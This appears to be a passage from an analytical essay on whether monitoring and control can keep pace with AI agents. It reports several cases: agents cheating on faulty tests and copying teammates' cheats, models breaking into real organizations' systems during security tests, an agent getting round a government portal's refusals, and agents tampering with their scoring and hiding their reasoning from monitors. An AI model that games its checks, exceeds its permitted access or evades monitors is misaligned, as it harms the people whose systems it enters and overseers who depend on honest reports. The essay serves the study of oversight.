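Reward hacking is common enough that evaluators find it fairly easily. In its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organization that tests AI models, mentions more than 100 solutions to its test tasks that it judged to be cheating.

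Anthropic used AI to flag training episodes with a related behaviour, in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. Late in training, this happened in 2.0% to 2.7% of episodes for five recent models. In the flagged episodes for one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the most common argument (42%) was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another 16%, the model guessed what was in the answer key. More than half of the flagged episodes, or about 1% to 2% of that model's training episodes, therefore involved reasoning about how the work would be graded. This is a mild form of reacting to an overseer.

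Vaid's experiments tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions banned any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. In most conditions the agent could also read a record of its teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the automatic check had accepted. There were 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, and about 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of that model's results:

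| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to human review. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it also cheated. The reviewer would get an excellent score on Manheim and Homewood's rough metric for oversight, which doesn't measure this spread.

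Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An institution that tested these agents one at a time would have expected about 7% to cheat.

Some of the results are also encouraging for oversight. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. In a smaller experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But 82% still cheated if the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty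 test in all 84 cases.

The spread was fast but could be stopped, and it depended on the model. The experiments used one kind of task with a deliberately faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that cheating can spread this way, but not how often it does in companies that use teams of agents.

### Intrusions that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag, from a simulated machine. Evaluators use retrieval of the flag as a proxy for whether the model can break into the machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them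 access.

The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for less than an hour. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third model, which Anthropic used for internal research, broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

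The earliest of these intrusions happened in April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found all three the next day. It notified the organizations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

This first search covered 141,006 test runs, only six of which involved an intrusion. Reviewers who read a random sample of one run in 1,000 would have had a 0.6% chance of seeing any of the six. A targeted search was the better method, but in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. People would have needed 920,000 hours to review those at six minutes each. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

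Anthropic's interpretation changed as well. In July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic said the models' own statements were not enough to support so strong a claim. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model generally continued until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified finishing its task, though they still sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Experts needed weeks to revise their view of a handful of transcripts, which is still short of Christiano's worry that oversight will become too hard for human reasoning.

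The evidence on whether these models react to oversight is mixed. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight in any of the incidents, and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### Whether newer models are safer

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models, and 22% for the older Opus 4.7, so it has not consistently risen or fallen with each release. In a separate test, Mythos 5 tried to leave a restricted environment 59% of the time, compared with 0% for Mythos 5.1.

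These rates are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the software running the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. Every harmful run also involved a model that correctly identified its surroundings as at least partly fake. These models may behave worse in tests than elsewhere, unlike Volkswagen's software, which behaved better in tests than on the road. Either way, a test result is a less reliable guide when a system's behaviour depends on whether it classifies the situation as a test.

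Anthropic thinks training explains part of the difference between the models. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised tasks that rewarded respecting limits and accepting failure. Employees found the other version much more usable, safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, and Anthropic released the more usable one. It now considers that decision a mistake. The decision is a small example of the short-term pressure on Clarke's list. The mistake also led to a correction, since further training with more of the missing kind of task reduced the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

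Karnofsky asks whether such training makes a model better or only makes its faults harder to see. There is some reason to think the improvement is real. Anthropic had not been closely tracking this tendency until it investigated the incidents, so its earlier training probably did not teach the newer models to do well on that particular measure. This evidence will become weaker over time because Anthropic now uses the simulated scenarios as a standard part of its pre-release testing.

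### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

The Anthropic incidents came from tests that told models to attack something, but the most prominent OpenAI case did not. In June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent questions about public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. When an Australian government site that publishes Medicare statistics refused it some of the information, the agent got around the restrictions. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint that the agent "didn’t accept no for an answer". OpenAI wanted an answer that the agent could obtain legitimately, but the agent pursued the answer without that limit.

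The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The portal held no individual medical records. According to TechRadar's *‘This situation is obviously unacceptable’*, the breach happened on 18 June and OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' activity. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, through a public inbox for reporting security flaws. It said it had spent the month between discovery and notification checking the facts. The government's own systems had not detected the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra.

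| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | At least 6 months |

In another case, outsiders made the facts public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar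 to examples it had already shared, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

OpenAI had some warning of its most serious incident, in which agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had already seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Its timeline includes an agent gaining unintended internet access on 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Like Knight Capital after its smaller loss in 2011, OpenAI had evidence of a weakness and did not fix enough of it in time.

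OpenAI deserves credit for its openness after the attack. It and two independent research firms published technical reports in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But disclosure still depends heavily on the companies. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

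### How developers supervise agents

Most agents work for ordinary users, who supervise them less formally than a laboratory would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports at least four kinds of supervision, based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers. Developers set restrictions before giving the agent a task, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs, and review the results. Human oversight therefore includes more than checking finished work, and much of it happens before the agent can do any harm.

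The review of results seems to be the weak point. Developers found code written by agents difficult to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. In Vaid's experiments, where the tests were faulty by design, that shortcut would have rejected every correct solution and accepted every cheat. Most real tests are not faulty, but a developer who relies entirely on tests has no independent way to check whether theirs are.

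The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers work at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The interviews show that such shortcuts exist, but not how common they are. The interviews probably understate the difficulty for most people, because these developers were frequent users who understood the technology well. More encouragingly, Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its programming agent more often. But users have to be watching to interrupt, and few people will watch a 34-hour run.

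### Late correction and impossible correction

This record gives some support to the case for monitoring. Developers found most of these incidents by searching their own records. They published embarrassing details, and Anthropic gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. The newest models did better in most of the follow-up tests. Detection took weeks or months, while Robodebt ran for more than four years.

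But that comparison makes the newer systems look better than they are. Robodebt was still taking money when the government stopped it, so stopping it prevented further harm. The runs that Anthropic investigated had ended long before anyone examined them, so the reviews could help prevent future intrusions but did not limit those. The damage stayed small mostly because the Medicare portal contained no personal records, the public software site's automatic security system removed the malicious package, and one model stopped by itself. Monitoring also became less dependable in some respects. OpenAI reported that its Astra model's written reasoning reveals much less about potential misbehaviour, and Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

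For speed, premise 3 is already true of some agents when people review their work only afterwards. Agents also search far more actions than a system that scores cases, although nobody has measured how strongly they optimize in ordinary use. The third condition has started to weaken, because models reason about how their work will be graded and sometimes answer differently when they expect an outside observer.

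The claim that people will be unable to correct the harm goes well beyond this evidence. The harm would have to be both severe and irreversible, or people would have to be unable to switch the systems off, either because people depend on them or because the systems resist. None of these incidents involved either. Vaid's cheating stopped when the networks moved to a new problem, and Anthropic's models became better behaved after changes in training. Someone who expects uncorrectable harm has to argue that greater capability will change this, but the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 show that a newer model from the same developer can behave much better than its predecessor.

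The absence of a larger disaster is not strong evidence against that expectation either. Christiano pointed out in 2019 that people who deal successfully with small failures may never see a medium-sized one before a failure they can't recover from. Until then, a developer whose monitoring works only on small problems could have the same record as one whose monitoring also works on large ones.

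## Whether monitoring can be made to keep pace

Premise 4 is that nothing in monitoring and review can compensate once a system optimizes strongly and has fast effects. This has to be judged on how the available tools work, because a good record on small problems is weak evidence that monitoring will cope with larger ones. Trading halts are an exception to the premise for one kind of fast system. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think similar engineering can work for advanced AI. Both also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, a paper critical of today's decision systems.

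### The case for control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, partly because people adopt new methods slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. People change their habits slowly elsewhere too. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. If advanced AI spreads like this, institutions will have years to find its faults before it controls anything important, and one of the conditions in premise 2 will still hold.

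Their other main argument is that power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. A brilliant system that can't send a message or move money has very little power. Many safety researchers doubt that people can keep very capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on *alignment*, getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capability from turning into power. They point out that engineers already do something like this in nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic tools handle whatever is too fast for people and people control the rest.

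They don't want a person to approve every act. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer would become a rubber stamp or the company would lose to a less careful rival. At the opposite extreme, a developer would rely on alignment and leave safety decisions entirely to the AI. Between the two, they see many options:

- Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
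- Monitors can watch it as it runs and call a person when it behaves unexpectedly.
- Fail-safes can put it into a safe state when it malfunctions.
- Under the rule of *least privilege*, it gets only the access its task requires.
- Designers can make its actions reversible.

Some of these measures would directly address the problem described in premise 3. An automatic stop shortens correction time, and reversible actions reduce the harm that correction cannot undo.

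Narayanan and Kapoor describe deception by AI as a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. In their view, defenders can inspect a model's internals and put several barriers in its way. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it a major one. This last safeguard looks weaker now that models reason about how people will grade their work, because good behaviour in a minor job may not carry over to a major one.

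### What they have revised

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They were more cautious a year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) states that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They still think that known methods would have prevented the attack, and they want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

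They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Because they underestimated how unevenly AI would improve, they also did not expect it to become good at hacking so soon.

The point about development weakens their original case the most. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against a model that its own developer is running, and this year's best-known incidents happened in developers' own tests. Kapoor and Narayanan made a related point in May 2026, that attackers can use AI to cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption.

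Other parts of their view haven't changed. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's effects to take decades. The September essay adds that the public learned about misbehaving agents while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That is true, but several of the organizations the agents broke into had noticed nothing, and developers found most of the cases by searching their own records.

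### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start rapidly improving itself between 2027 and 2035. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group's example is a chatbot built into a major website that called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to choose a product. It worries most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces.

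Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is different from reliance on it. In their newsletter, they note that surveys of doctors count uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In one survey, only 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are old, but the distinction is still useful.

A hospital that buys a poor diagnostic tool mainly harms its own patients, so the total harm depends on how many hospitals buy one. An AI company that loses control of its agents can harm organizations that never adopted AI. The risk of that kind of harm depends most on the least careful company, and a slow average pace of adoption does little to reduce it.

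The two sides are closer on control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in any safety plan. It thinks control measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and did little on its own, and would buy time to find something better if AI were close to human level. It expects them to fail beyond that level. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but nothing will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies don't rely on passwords alone but also try to make sure their own people are loyal, which the group compares to alignment.

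The comparison assumes that the AI will be far more capable than its overseers and hostile to them, but neither is certain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Much of the dispute over premise 4 is therefore about how capable AI will become.

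### Why employees are a poor comparison

People often defend oversight of AI by pointing out that companies already supervise employees who could do great damage. Google DeepMind used this reasoning in a *safety case* for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers. To cause severe harm under similar oversight, an AI would then need to be as stealthy as those people and have some awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model fell short of this.

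Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the comparison between overseeing AI and overseeing people depends on three claims DeepMind had not established: that ordinary oversight has worked well on people, that companies supervise AI at least as closely, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight.

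Their examples for human oversight are Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both show that a disastrous change can pass through normal controls without anyone hiding it, so severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. But both were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur would succeed.

Companies may also supervise AI less closely than they supervise staff, because close supervision is expensive and people relax as they come to trust a system. DeepMind described its oversight without specifying who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in, or how they would shut the model down.

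The differences between AI and people may be the most serious problem. AI works faster and can produce more than anyone can read, and copies of a model share its faults. If 1% of employees would take a dangerous shortcut under pressure, about ten people in a staff of 1,000 would do it, probably at different times, and the other 990 could report them. If instead there is a 1% chance that a model has the same flaw, and the company runs 1,000 copies, the average number of copies that would take the shortcut is still ten. But the actual number is either zero or all 1,000, and if it is all of them, there are no sound copies left to report the problem.

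Barrett and colleagues set out to find weaknesses and had little contact with DeepMind, which had already listed several of these problems. They were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Their review shows that the safety case was incomplete but doesn't establish that Gemini was dangerous. It also leaves open whether controls designed for AI, which don't depend on the comparison with employees, could do better.

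### Automated monitors

An automated monitor is usually another AI model. It reads an agent's actions, and often the reasoning the agent writes out before acting, and flags anything suspicious. Because it works at machine speed, it is the most direct substitute for review that humans no longer have time to do.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one OpenAI model watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The monitor was weaker than the model it watched, which is encouraging for any plan to have simpler AI oversee more capable AI.

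Subtle sabotage is harder to spot. *SHADE-Arena* (2025) tested whether monitors could distinguish agents with a hidden harmful task from honest ones. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, in the same range as Epic's updated sepsis model.

The best figures on false alarms come from filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that such filters cut the success rate of attempts to defeat a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It reduces computation by running a simple check on everything and a more intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. But these filters judge conversations, and a monitor that has to judge a long series of actions has many more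 chances to be wrong.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's first search for intrusions covered 141,006 test runs, six of which contained one. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, people would have to read about 1,410 false alarms to find at most six real cases. At six minutes each, the false alarms would take 141 hours to read, compared with 14,100 hours for all the runs, which would make the monitor well worth using for a review after the fact.

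Stopping an agent in time is harder, because the monitor has to judge each action as it happens. In one of the runs Anthropic investigated, the agent took more than 1,800 actions before it found its real target. If a monitor wrongly stopped 0.1% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 83% of harmless runs of that length. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could raise at most about one false alarm per 180,000 actions. An operator who can't get near that rate will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or turn off the automatic stop, much as the University of Michigan turned off its sepsis alerts.

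Monitors also depend on conditions that may not last. Reading a model's reasoning greatly improves monitoring only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques rest on properties of current models that future ones may lack, and OpenAI's Astra already reveals less in its reasoning. Reid and colleagues also point out that an organization can govern all its own agents, but not the other organizations' agents they deal with.

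The monitors' errors must also be independent. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful acts will together miss only 1% if their errors are unrelated, but they could miss the full 10% if they are copies of one model. Barrett and colleagues add that AI may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI, so a flaw in one model could weaken the checks on the next.

#### The monitor as a proxy

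Developers want agents to do no harm, but a monitor measures only whether they look harmless to another model. That measure is a proxy, with the usual problems of proxies. Baker and colleagues saw this when they rewarded an agent for reasoning that the monitor approved of. A little of this training improved the agent, but with too much, it still cheated and stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning, which was the evidence the monitor relied on.

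Developers can avoid directly training a model to evade a monitor by never training it on the monitor's verdicts. They may still do so indirectly if they keep changing the model until the monitor stops flagging it and then release it. One precaution is to reserve a separate monitor whose results are not used in training or in choosing between versions, as an auditor might use a measure that the manufacturer hasn't seen.

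Agents can also tamper with the proxy used to score them. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, outside investigators found that some of the OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack tried to interfere with their scoring, and that others explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity. A monitor is therefore much more useful if it works from records that the agent can't change.

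### Limits on optimization and access

Developers can make the system search less hard instead of trying to catch its bad actions. For instance, they can use a quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% of options. The earlier example of picking the best of many options gives a rough idea of how much performance this loses, which depends on whether the proxy's errors are normally distributed or heavy-tailed.

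| How the system chooses | Target gain, normal errors | Target gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Best of a million | 3.4 | 0.004 |

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, choosing from the top 1% gives up nearly half of what the strongest search would gain. If they are heavy-tailed, choosing from the top 1% gains about 70 times as much as the strongest search, though picking the best of ten does even better. So the right limit depends on how often the proxy is wildly wrong, which developers may not know. Marklund and colleagues' result that some optimization is better than none doesn't help much here, since it doesn't show how much to use.

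Limits on access are easier to understand and enforce. A research agent may need to read public websites but not to log in to them or publish software. These limits have to be technical, because telling the models in Anthropic's tests that they were offline did not protect anyone.

The time human approval takes depends on how selective the limits are. If a person took 30 seconds to approve each of an agent's 1,800 actions, one run would take 15 hours of that person's time. If approval were needed only for actions that could change something outside the agent's workspace, and those made up 2% of the total, it would take 18 minutes. Most of the benefit of automation would remain, as long as the developer had correctly identified the dangerous actions.

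Companies also have to be willing to accept this drawback. Anthropic released the more usable version of Mythos 5, even though the other had training in respecting limits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. But they recognize that market pressure didn't work this way for social media, partly because social harms are hard to trace to a particular product. By that reasoning, the market will reward careful control of agents only where victims can find out whose agent harmed them, and some of this year's victims didn't know anything had happened.

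### Slower deployment

Developers can also leave more time for correction by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. That month, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* had complained that AI companies call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through.

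The six-week delay probably gains very little time by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan see a similar problem with government restrictions on AI, since they think adversaries can match the leading models within months. They prefer to strengthen society's defences, though they accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

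Six weeks could still be worth much more than three days if Anthropic uses the delay to build better controls. Other companies could also benefit if Anthropic shared that work.

The 14-day wait addresses the risk that a flawed model will help build its successor, which slow adoption by customers does not address. But two weeks is short compared with how long developers took to find this year's incidents. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to find its earliest intrusion. A wait before research use also wouldn't prevent harm during testing, when both incidents happened.

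#### Reporting deadlines

New laws set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents to the authorities, and The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main ones. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require them to report within 72 hours.

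These periods start when the developer learns of the incident. According to the Hindustan Times, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. The table shows when reports would have been due if both laws had been in force and had covered this attack and the Medicare breach.

| Days after the incident began | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
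|---|---|---|
| OpenAI noticed a problem | 8 | 54 |
| New York's deadline | 11 | 57 |
| California's 15-day deadline | 23 | 69 |

Even the faster deadline would have come more than a week after the attack on Hugging Face was over. The Australian government, which heard from OpenAI only on day 84, would have known much sooner if the state authorities had passed the report on. But neither law would have made OpenAI notice sooner, and at least one critic thinks laws of this kind wouldn't have covered these events.

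Reporting can't stop an agent that finishes its work in two days. But it may help prevent the next incident, because other developers can check for the same weakness. Reports of near misses would be especially useful for this. OpenAI, for example, had seen an agent gain unintended internet access in May, several weeks before the attack.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of premise 4 need evidence that control fails even when companies have installed it properly. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the matter if, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, known methods would have prevented it. A much stronger case would be an agent that caused serious harm despite tight technical limits on its access, an automatic stop, and a monitor that had played no part in its training. Supporters would also have to show that such failures become more common as models improve, even when developers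 put more effort into control.

Critics of the premise have to show that monitors catch harmful acts that agents choose themselves, not only those that researchers plant. They also have to show that false alarms are rare enough for operators to leave the automatic stop on. Both results must hold across several generations of models, including models whose reasoning reveals little. Critics also need evidence that even the least careful developers use the controls, because one such developer can harm everyone else.

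Testing can provide only part of this evidence. To be 95% confident that a serious failure happens in fewer than one run in a million, a developer needs about three million representative runs with no such failure. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers in other industries often aim for failure rates near one in a billion when lives are at stake. Showing that with the same confidence would take about three billion runs. They also warn that results for one version of a model don't guarantee the safety of the next, and AI companies update their models continually.
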